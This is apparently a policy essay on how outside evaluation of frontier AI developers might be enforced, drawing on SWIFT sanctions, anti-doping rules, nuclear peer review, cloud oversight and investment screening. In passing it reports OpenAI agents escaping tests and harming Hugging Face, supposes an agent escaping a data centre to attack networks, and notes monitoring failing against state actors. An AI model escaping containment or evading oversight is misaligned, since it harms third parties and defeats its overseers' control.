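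The controls have some effect despite smuggling. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A company that buys smuggled chips also pays more and cannot easily get Nvidia to repair them. The controls seem to have made it harder, but not impossible, for Chinese developers to build frontier models. That appears to be a larger effect than the Kimberley Process had on smugglers in the Central African Republic.

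### An uncertified America

No country currently requires an AI certificate of this kind for market access, so an American developer that refuses an outside evaluator loses no market access by doing so.

Suppose thirty countries set up the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, and certified only countries that require evaluation before release by law. The United States has no such federal law, so it would be uncertified, and the thirty would have to ban AI from every American developer, including any that had volunteered for evaluation. Many hospitals, banks and ministries would struggle to replace American AI, whereas a jeweller can buy diamonds that don't come from Marange. The thirty countries could not easily cut off the developers' chips either, because American companies design most of them and Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, depends on the United States for its defence.

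If the United States joined, the refusal would break American law and an American regulator would have to deal with it. If the regulator did nothing, the organisation could threaten to withdraw the country's certificate. Other American developers would then have good reason to demand action against the company, because they could lose their foreign customers over its refusal. But the threat would work only if the other members could withdraw the certificate without American consent, which the Kimberley Process's rules would not allow.

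Belfield's plan would add pressure within the United States, because regulators could stop a developer that rejected oversight from acquiring more chips. The developer would keep the chips it had and could use them to run the model it had just released. The penalty would mainly affect its next model, unless regulators could also block releases, which Belfield suggests as a later step.

A developer in Abu Dhabi would be in a weaker position. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates since 2023, so even without an international agreement, American officials could hold up the developer's next order until it admitted an evaluator.

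## SWIFT and other private networks with membership rules

Customs officers enforce the Kimberley Process, so it works only where governments run it properly. Some private networks can exclude a business without help from customs officers. A bank that loses access to SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, finds it very hard to do business abroad. SWIFT, which is owned by banks rather than states, is a chokepoint, meaning a service that companies need and few providers control. If a private body controlled a similar chokepoint for AI developers, it might be able to impose safety rules through its membership terms. But SWIFT has cut banks off mostly because governments ordered it to or threatened it.

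### How SWIFT works

In the early 1970s, banks sent payment instructions abroad by telex, and a single payment often took more than ten messages. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) to replace telex. European banks also feared that Citibank, an American bank, would otherwise impose its own system on them (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023, *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*). SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law. According to SWIFT, its roughly 2,400 shareholders elect 25 directors, and more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries use the network.

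A new user must fit one of the categories that the shareholders have approved and must obey its local law. SWIFT can also expel a user for conduct out of line with "generally accepted business conduct principles", as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that backed cutting Iran off from SWIFT, notes in *SWIFT Sanctions* (2018). That clause is vague enough to cover almost any conduct, so in principle SWIFT could regulate its users strictly.

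The central banks of eleven rich countries oversee SWIFT together with the European Central Bank, and Belgium's central bank leads the group. They look mainly at whether the network is secure and reliable. Belgium does not regulate SWIFT as a payment system because it doesn't hold or settle money. Cipriani and colleagues find that the overseers rely mostly on cooperation and moral suasion. In 2012 a wider forum gave more central banks a place in these discussions, including those of China and Russia, but some Russian banks were still cut off from SWIFT in 2022.

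Losing access to SWIFT can hurt a bank badly, even though SWIFT is only a messaging service. Suppose an Iranian importer owes euros to a supplier in South Korea. The importer's bank in Tehran keeps its euros in an account at a correspondent bank in Frankfurt. It sends the Frankfurt bank a message to take the sum from that account and pass it to the European bank that holds euros for the supplier's bank in Seoul. SWIFT carries the instructions, while the money moves between accounts in Europe. If the Tehran bank were expelled from SWIFT, most correspondent banks would rather close its account than accept instructions by fax or phone, check by hand that they were genuine, and explain to their regulator why they were still dealing with an expelled bank.

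### Disconnecting Iran

In early 2012 the US Senate was considering a bill that would let the president sanction SWIFT if it continued to serve Iran's central bank and other blacklisted Iranian banks. The sanctions could have applied to SWIFT's directors and shareholders, according to the law firm Crowell's *Congress Readies Its Cudgel*. Those shareholders include large banks that need access to dollars. President Obama's Treasury tried to stop the measure, warning that SWIFT might give the United States less help tracking terrorist money, but the senators went ahead.

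SWIFT announced that it would disconnect the banks once it had clarity from the EU. In March 2012 the EU prohibited it from serving the Iranian banks on the EU's own sanctions list, and it complied. The American bill did not become law until August. The US Code's *Reports on, and authorization of imposition of sanctions with respect to* (2021) shows that by then Congress was praising the EU for its ban and exempting any provider that had already cut off much the same banks under its own country's law. The American threat had therefore changed European policy, or at least sped it up, before the threat had legal force.

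Iran's economy shrank by 5.8% that year, according to an estimate that FDD cites, but sanctions on Iranian oil took effect in the same months, and nobody can cleanly separate their effect from that of the SWIFT ban. Some of the expelled banks kept moving money by leasing phone and fax lines from banks in Dubai, Turkey and China, or by going through Iranian banks that were still connected. *The pros and cons of a SWIFT response* describes such workarounds as slow and expensive, and reports that the ban was one of the first sanctions Iran asked to have lifted.

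Many of the banks rejoined in January 2016 under the Iran nuclear deal. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal and gave SWIFT six months to disconnect them again. This time the EU opposed disconnection. It had stayed in the deal, and it tried to keep SWIFT from complying by using its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to follow certain American sanctions. The US Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, warned that SWIFT had to disconnect the banks "to avoid sanctions exposure", as IntelliNews' *SWIFT suspends Iranian banks’ use of interbank transfer network* reported. On 5 November SWIFT suspended some of the banks. It said only that it was protecting the stability and integrity of the global financial system, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018).

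No European law required the suspension, and one arguably forbade it. Four years earlier, Swift (2014) had said it would not disconnect anyone unilaterally "as a result of political pressure". *La weaponizzazione di SWIFT* (Olini, 2026) attributes the American influence to an overlap between SWIFT's European governance and the reach of US jurisdiction, which lets the US government put pressure on a Belgian cooperative without changing its formal structure. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a clearing house called INSTEX so that companies could still trade with Iran. It completed only one transaction, for medical equipment in March 2020, before its owners closed it in 2023.

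### Disconnecting Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU again ordered Swift to disconnect banks, in consultation with the United States, Britain and Canada. Swift disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March, citing an EU regulation of 1 March. It disconnected three Belarusian banks that month and a second group of banks in June, citing further regulations (Swift, 2022). France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, had called the measure a "financial nuclear weapon", but the first list left out Sberbank and Gazprombank, two of Russia's largest banks. They were left out because Europe still needed Russian energy and a way to pay for it (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Sberbank lost its access in June, while Gazprombank, which handled many of the gas payments, kept its connection that year.

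The best measurement comes from *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (2023), a study by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. It compared the euro payments of sanctioned and unsanctioned Russian banks through TARGET2, the eurozone's system for large transfers, before and after each measure. Payments to and from a bank almost stopped once the EU excluded it from SWIFT or froze its assets, and exclusion from SWIFT seemed to have the strongest effect of any measure. The study did not look for evasion, so some of the money may have taken other routes.

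Russia had been preparing such a route since 2014, when Western politicians first talked of cutting it off. Its central bank built a messaging system called SPFS, which carried about a fifth of Russian domestic transfers in 2021 but found few users beyond the former Soviet Union. China's CIPS is more ambitious because it both carries messages and settles payments in renminbi. Cipriani and colleagues put its payment volume at about 0.3% of SWIFT's, and most of its transactions still used SWIFT messages. It has since grown to 193 direct and 1,573 indirect participants at the end of 2025, compared with 19 and 176 at its launch in 2015, according to China Daily.

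The EU now punishes foreign banks that join the Russian system, SPFS. The law firm Ashurst reports that by May 2026 the EU had banned Europeans from doing any business with 70 Russian banks, and with four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan that had connected to SPFS or a similar system. In July it also froze the assets of 94 banks and major financial institutions, according to EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*. Excluding banks from SWIFT evidently needed a lot of support from ordinary sanctions.

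### Did SWIFT ever decide for itself?

SWIFT says it has "no authority to make sanctions decisions", and its refusals to expel banks mostly support this. From 2004, human rights groups asked it to expel banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, and in 2014 pro-Palestinian groups asked it to expel Israeli banks. SWIFT refused both requests. It also refused to exclude Russia when the European Parliament called for this in a non-binding resolution in 2014.

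The closest SWIFT has come to disciplining members under its own rules was with North Korea. In March 2017 Belgium stopped SWIFT from serving North Korean banks that were under UN sanctions. The following week SWIFT disconnected the country's remaining banks as well, although no Belgian or EU law required this. It said that they no longer met its operating criteria but never explained which ones. A European Commission spokesperson called it "a commercial matter for SWIFT". However, hardly any government would defend these banks.

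A private gatekeeper for AI would probably also enforce the wishes of whichever government could hurt it most. For the large American cloud companies, that is the government of the United States, where the developers are also based.

### Anti-doping rules and the athlete who refuses a test

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) does discipline people under rules of its own. It is a private foundation under Swiss law with its main office in Montreal, and sports bodies and governments share its board and its costs. Most athletes have never signed a contract with it. Its World Anti-Doping Code reaches a swimmer, for instance, through a chain of agreements:

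1. The International Olympic Committee requires the international federation for each Olympic sport to accept the Code.
2. World Aquatics, the swimming federation, puts the Code into its own rules and makes national federations follow them.
3. A national federation makes every swimmer accept those rules before competing.
4. Disputes at international level go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, which can ban the swimmer from competitions everywhere.

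Under the World Anti-Doping Code, refusing a test is itself an offence, like obstruction at the World Bank, and the standard ban is four years. In September 2018 testers came to the home of Sun Yang, a Chinese Olympic champion. He disputed their credentials, and a security guard smashed the container holding his blood sample. The swimming federation's panel cleared him, but WADA appealed and the arbitrators banned him for eight years. Switzerland's supreme court threw out that decision because of one arbitrator's tweets about China, and in 2021 a new panel imposed a ban of four years and three months. An AI developer that wanted to keep an evaluator out would probably also start by questioning the evaluator's credentials, so a rule against refusal must state clearly who is qualified to evaluate.

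The athletes have fairly little choice about consenting. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had no real choice about arbitration, since refusing would have meant giving up her living from the sport. WADA's power depends on that lack of choice, and athletes can't set up another Olympics. A frontier developer has more options because it can sell its model to anyone who will pay.

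WADA also has trouble enforcing its rules when a government breaks them. After investigators exposed state-run doping in Russia, WADA imposed a four-year ban on the country's name and flag at major events. The arbitrators cut the ban to two years and let many Russian athletes compete under another label.

### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) looks closer to what AI developers might accept. American power companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They realised that one badly run plant could destroy the whole industry. Some AI executives now express roughly the same worry about their own industry.

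INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies, examine each American nuclear plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear at an annual meeting how their peers have done. The insurer that the nuclear companies jointly own requires its members to belong to INPO, and a low grade can raise a member's premiums. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can read INPO's reports.

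Much of this may not work without the regulator. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes what happened at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years and got little response. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the operating company's directors, and within months its top executives had left. The letter seems to have mattered, but the Commission's shutdown was already costing the plant money every day when it arrived.

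The power companies also had less reason to hide embarrassing mistakes from one another. Most sold electricity in their own territory and did not compete for customers, so they could share a mistake without losing business to a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many of the same people, so either could lose business by doing the same.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for biological risks, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025 its members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

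The Forum has no inspectors and does not grade its members. It can't fine a company or block a model's release, and no insurer or regulator is known to treat members differently from non-members. A company that left would lose access to some useful information and perhaps a little reputation. The Forum could conceivably become stronger, as INPO did with the regulator's encouragement, but its members fund it, and none has much reason to give it a say over which models they release.

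### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

A developer that rents its compute looks more like a bank on SWIFT, because its cloud provider can cut off its access. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify any customer that uses enough compute to train a frontier model, as banks must identify their customers. The cloud companies would report high-risk customers and refuse service to those the government named. Egan and Heim prefer this to relying on chip export controls alone, because a cloud company can end access at any moment, while a seller can't take back a chip.

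In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by restricting service. They think most of this is feasible with data that cloud companies already collect for billing. A provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and roughly how much compute it has used. But it currently can't tell whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation without looking at the customer's code and data, so it would have to learn from someone else that a developer had turned an evaluator away.

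Cloud companies sometimes cut off customers on their own initiative. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, for failing to remove violent posts. Parler sued, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, and the site was down for about a month until it found another host. But Parler was a small customer. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which also rents compute from them, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. All three would be reluctant to cut off a company that is a major customer and a large investment.

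A government could order them to, as the EU ordered SWIFT. The United States took a small step in that direction in 2023, when President Biden ordered officials to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A larger problem with the scheme is that some developers own their data centres, including Google, Meta and, in Memphis, xAI. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't be able to escape the rules by calling its compute internal, while Egan and Heim leave in-house compute for further research. The rules could easily be extended to in-house compute on paper, but Google's data centre managers would then be policing Google's AI researchers, and both work for the same chief executive. Somebody outside the company would have to check, most obviously a government inspector.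 Strict rules for rented compute would also give developers another reason to build their own.

Cloud providers' controls also lose their force once a model's weights are public, because people can run the model on their own machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI models while people are using them. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but they work when the company cooperates and the user has modest skill. The paper found none that would be adequate against a determined state running the model itself.

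### Licensed private regulators

A private body could attract developers by offering them something instead of threatening to take something away. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests protection from lawsuits. (Dean Ball later advised the Trump White House on AI policy for several months.) His plan works like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators. They must be technically competent and independent of the industry.
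2. A developer chooses one of them and volunteers for certification. The regulator audits it once a year against published safety and security standards.
3. In return, people whom the developer's customers harm by misusing a model cannot sue the developer for damages.
4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the regulator's rules, or if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
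5. The commission can withdraw a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer that the regulator certified then loses its protection too.

The last step would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, because each developer there would depend on the good behaviour of the others, much as nuclear operators do. Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones, whose suppliers are seldom liable for what their customers do with them. He also thinks private regulators would work across borders more easily than governments, which is partly why he prefers them to a global AI agency.

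Critics can fairly object that this bargain would leave victims to bear the losses. If a criminal used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue only the criminal, who might be abroad and have no money. The protection is also worth most to developers where courts would otherwise hold them liable, and American courts have barely begun to decide when they would. If the risk of liability turned out to be small, developers would have little reason to sign up.

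Ball's plan deliberately leaves out accidents inside the company. If a model escapes from a developer's own tests and harms someone, the developer remains fully liable. That seems right, but OpenAI's agents did something very similar in July 2026, with Hugging Face as the victim, so the plan would add little pressure to prevent accidents like the most prominent one so far. The plan also needs a law, and the regulator's power comes from the legislature that grants the protection from liability. A California bill along these lines stalled in 2025.

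### The antitrust problem

If developers or cloud companies ran such a system without a law authorising it, they could face antitrust suits. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' rule against members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would put lives at risk. The Court held, in effect, that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

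In an older case that is even closer to AI, the American Gas Association refused its seal of approval to a burner designed by a company called Radiant, and gas suppliers in the association then refused to supply gas for it. In 1961 the Supreme Court let Radiant sue. A group of cloud companies that refused to host uncertified models would be in a rather similar position. Courts have since become more tolerant of standards bodies that follow fair procedures, so the group might well win, but only after years of litigation.

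On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. The case looks difficult for the subscribers because similar public statements are not an agreement, and courts usually want evidence that competitors coordinated. Still, it shows that even talking about restraint carries some legal risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

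Most antitrust experts seem to be closer to Altman's position. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published several experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A good precedent is the 2014 announcement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The same reasoning would cover warnings about dangerous model behaviour. In 2023 Egan and Heim had asked for this kind of guidance for cloud companies.

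Guidance would be much less useful for an agreement to pause training or boycott a developer. It tells companies what regulators intend to do, but it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Companies that wanted protection from lawsuits would need an act of Congress, and European competition law would still apply to them in Europe. This helps explain why SWIFT waited for an EU regulation before expelling the banks in 2012, since it could then tell them that it had no choice.

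### Switching off the developer

An American developer that refuses an outside evaluator faces no penalty under the Frontier Model Forum's rules. A code like the World Anti-Doping Agency's would punish the refusal itself, perhaps with a ban on new releases for a set period. Enforcing the ban would require every large cloud company and app store to refuse the developer's new models, and they would probably want a law supporting them first.

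If the developer rented its compute, one cloud company acting alone could seriously disrupt its work. The company could put the condition in its own contract, which is much safer under antitrust law than a joint boycott, and suspend service when the evaluator reported a refusal. The developer might then need months to find enough spare chips elsewhere. A developer with its own data centres would still release the model on schedule.

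Insurance might give developers a reason to accept evaluators. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had turned one away, and business customers often require their suppliers to be insured. But the largest developers could afford to insure themselves, and no law requires them to carry the kind of insurance that nuclear reactor operators need.

Private card networks have changed a company's conduct within days. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper column about videos of child abuse on the site, and Pornhub took down millions of videos from unverified users. No government had ordered this. Many people pay for chatbots by card, so the two networks could hurt a developer's consumer business, though large corporate customers can pay by bank transfer. Both networks are American companies, and the US government can also press financial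 firms to keep a customer. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that turn away lawful businesses for political reasons, and a developer that lost its card payments over a safety test would surely argue that it had been turned away for such reasons.

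## Investment screening

SWIFT and similar private networks have mostly cut companies off when a government wanted them to. When foreign money is involved, a government can also impose conditions on a particular company directly, through investment screening. Officials review a foreign investor's plan to buy a company or take a stake in it, and they can allow the deal, forbid it, or allow it on conditions.

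National governments screen foreign investments, and no international body can block a deal. But national screening can bind named companies from other countries without a treaty or a UN vote, and governments increasingly coordinate it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, runs the best-known system. In its report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS described helping allies set up their own screening and said the United States had secured commitments on investment security in trade agreements for the first time.

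### How an American review works

1. **Trigger.** A foreign buyer wants control of an American business. A smaller stake can also count if the business has sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, and the investor would get a board seat, technical information or a say in decisions. Most companies file voluntarily, though the law requires it for some deals. CFIUS can also open a review by itself, even after a deal has closed.
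2. **Review.** CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a short filing. A full one gets up to 45 days of review and, if necessary, another 45 of investigation.
3. **Mitigation.** If officials find a risk, they can negotiate a mitigation agreement, a contract that sets security conditions for the deal. The company might have to keep certain technology away from the foreign owner, accept a director whom the government has approved, or pay for independent audits.
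4. **Referral to the president.** If no conditions would be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The president can block it or, if it has closed, order the buyer to sell. This happened to two deals filed in 2025, while the companies in seven others gave up after CFIUS raised security concerns.
5. **Monitoring.** Government agencies check that companies keep their promises. At the end of 2025 they were monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. That year they made 40 site visits, on which they interviewed staff and inspected records and computer systems.

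These inspection rights are much stronger than anything an outside evaluator of AI models has, but the government is using them less. The 40 visits were about half the 2024 total, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. CFIUS cleared about 15% of deals with mitigation in 2023 and 8% in 2024, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), and about 7% in 2025. The Trump administration also wants to replace open-ended agreements with tasks that a company can finish by a set date. A duty to let evaluators test every new model would be the kind of open-ended agreement it is trying to avoid.

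### Penalties for broken agreements

A company that breaks a mitigation agreement can owe $5 million per violation or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. In 2024 T-Mobile, an American phone company under German control, agreed to pay $60 million, the largest penalty so far but less than seven hours of its revenue. It had signed an agreement in 2018 to get approval for its merger with Sprint, and CFIUS found that it later failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly.

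Officials also found violations in 2025 but do not appear to have penalised anyone for breaking an agreement, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 annual report*. CFIUS says many violations do not lead to a penalty because it often works with the company to fix the problem. It can also reopen a review after a serious breach, and the investor could then lose its stake. That risk probably matters more to a large investor than the fines CFIUS has imposed so far.

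### The EU's cooperation mechanism

All 27 EU countries had screening laws by April 2026, according to Weil's *Tighter borders, higher stakes* (2026), but there is no central review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) sets common minimum rules, which apply from 17 January 2028. Foreign investors will then need approval before they take an influential stake in a company that develops certain kinds of AI, including the general-purpose models that EU law classes as posing systemic risk.

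Suppose an American company wanted to buy Mistral. France would have 45 days for an initial review and could then start an in-depth investigation. If the case met the EU's criteria for high risk, France would have to notify the other member states and the European Commission, which could comment or suggest conditions. France would have to give their views "due consideration" and explain any disagreement, but it alone would decide, even if Germany thought the sale was dangerous.

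The conditions can cover who runs the company, who has access to its technology, and how it protects itself from cyberattacks. Governments must be able to penalise investors who break these conditions, and can record serious or repeated breaches in a database that all member states share. An investor that broke conditions in France could therefore have more trouble with its next purchase in Poland.

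### American money going abroad

The United States also restricts outbound investment. Since January 2025, it has required Americans to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and has banned others. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

Congress put the programme into law in December 2025, and on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed much stricter rules. They would ban American investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, whereas the current ban depends on what a system is for and how much compute was used to train it (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules*, 2026). The rules would also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many purely financial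 ones, such as stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). The public can comment until 7 December. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue final rules, and the existing ones stay in force until then (Steptoe, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*).

The law encourages officials to coordinate with allies, and the EU began considering a similar programme in 2025 (Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026)). But these controls bind American investors, not Chinese developers, and a complete ban would leave the investors with nothing to offer developers in exchange for safety testing.

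### TikTok and the order nobody carried out

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without seeking approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), and later merged it into TikTok. CFIUS opened a review two years later, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. ByteDance sued, and the Biden administration put the order on hold while it negotiated. TikTok offered to store Americans' data with the software company Oracle and to give the government a way to shut the app down, but officials decided that this was not enough.

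In April 2024 Congress passed a law that banned app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American business by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), and TikTok went offline for less than a day. After returning to office, President Trump told officials not to enforce the law. He extended the pause several times, the last by 120 days in September 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*.

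A sale closed on 22 January 2026, almost five and a half years after the first order. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX together own 45% of the new American company (Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026)), while ByteDance keeps 19.9% (SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026)). Some still doubt that this settled the security problem, and in July a House committee arranged to question TikTok's American security chief about Chinese involvement (Rozen's *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (2026)).

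The 2024 law worked better than the 2020 order, probably because it threatened American companies such as Apple and Google, which could not ignore it. But it took effect a year late because the president did not want to enforce it. A frontier developer with allies in the White House might get a similar delay.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. American officials had worried about G42's ties to China. They could not use CFIUS, because the money was leaving the United States, and the outbound rules did not exist yet. But G42 wanted advanced American chips, which need an export licence, so it had good reason to accept conditions.

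Microsoft and G42 signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The US and Emirati governments helped shape the terms, but the parties were the two companies. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and to follow rules on security and the responsible use of AI. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft would therefore not have to rely on Emirati courts, much as the unions in the Bangladesh Accord did not have to rely on Bangladeshi ones.

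Of these cases, this agreement comes closest to an international safety contract with an AI company. But Microsoft enforces it, and might hesitate to punish a breach because it has a large investment in G42 and a seat on its board. The companies have not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much of it concerns the safety of models rather than the theft of technology. American officials were apparently satisfied, since they later licensed Microsoft to ship tens of thousands of advanced chips to the Emirates.

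### China unwinds the Manus purchase

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. On 29 December Meta bought the company for about $2 billion. Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one in a deal outside China, as Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* points out.

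China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Manus executives reportedly could not leave China during the review (The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta's US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026)). On 27 April, China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to cancel it. According to Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of an AI company under the review rules China introduced in 2021.

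The order was a single sentence with no explanation. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which suggests that officials cared more about where the business came from than where its owners had registered it.

Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By September the founders were running the company again, though it was still unclear who would own it, and Tencent, a Chinese technology group, was discussing a large stake (China Money Network, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2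 Billion Deal*, 2026).

China achieved its aim with Manus in months, while the United States needed more than five years with TikTok. Meta risked losing the more than $18 billion a year it receives from Chinese advertisers, and China could put pressure on Manus's founders personally. The case also shows that a developer can move its legal seat and staff abroad and still not escape its original government. But nothing suggests that China wanted to make Manus safer.

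### Money that needs no approval

Investment screening applies only to certain transactions, and the largest AI developers can avoid them. Google and Meta can fund their AI work from their own revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken money from foreign investors, including Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. But a foreign investor can usually avoid an American review by taking a minority stake without a board seat, access to technical secrets or influence over decisions.

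A public share sale is even harder to screen. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. A foreign pension fund that buys a few thousand shares gets no control, so its purchase triggers no review. The EU's new rules also exclude purely financial investments.

Screening is more useful when a developer is young and needs a buyer. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014, when Britain had no modern screening law. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the sale, but Google never revealed who sat on it. Since 2022, many foreign purchases of AI companies have needed the British government's approval. If the government had had this power in 2014, it could have made Google's promise enforceable. It is too late to do this for the companies that now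 lead the field.

### Could allies set safety conditions together?

Allied governments could agree to approve foreign investment in a frontier developer only if the developer admitted an evaluator from a common list. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi could impose the same condition without a screening law by writing it into their investment contracts. But a developer that can raise $81 billion from the public can refuse the funds' money.

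Data centres give governments more to bargain with, because a developer that wants to build one abroad needs land, electricity and permits. If one country demanded outside evaluation, the developer could build in a neighbouring country instead, so the countries would have to act together. The EU could help organise this, since its new screening regulation lets members cooperate with countries outside the bloc. However, the regulation leaves each member free to decide whether to screen new facilities, and members that want data centres might prefer not to.

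It is also unclear whether "national security" covers testing AI models. American law lets the president and CFIUS consider almost any factor they think appropriate, and presidents have interpreted the term broadly. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, President Trump required it to give the government a "golden share", which lets him veto plant closures and a move of the headquarters. If presidents can use national security to protect steelworkers' jobs, they can surely also apply it to a model that helps people make biological weapons.

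Causation is a harder problem, because CFIUS can impose conditions only for a risk that the deal itself creates. A lawyer could argue that foreign investment doesn't create the risk from a dangerous model, since the model would be just as dangerous if all its developer's shareholders were American. European governments would face a similar objection. Under the EU regulation, they can restrict investment because of threats to "the survival of the population", but they should first consider whether other laws could deal with the problem.

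The argument for conditions is stronger for data centres, because a new one brings new risks to the country where it is built. Thieves could steal a model from it, or an AI agent could escape and attack local networks. Governments could therefore more easily justify rules on physical security and on containing agents than a general right to test models before release.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

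The American government can put pressure on a developer even when no foreign investor is involved. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier's products out of defence contracts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions.

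A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

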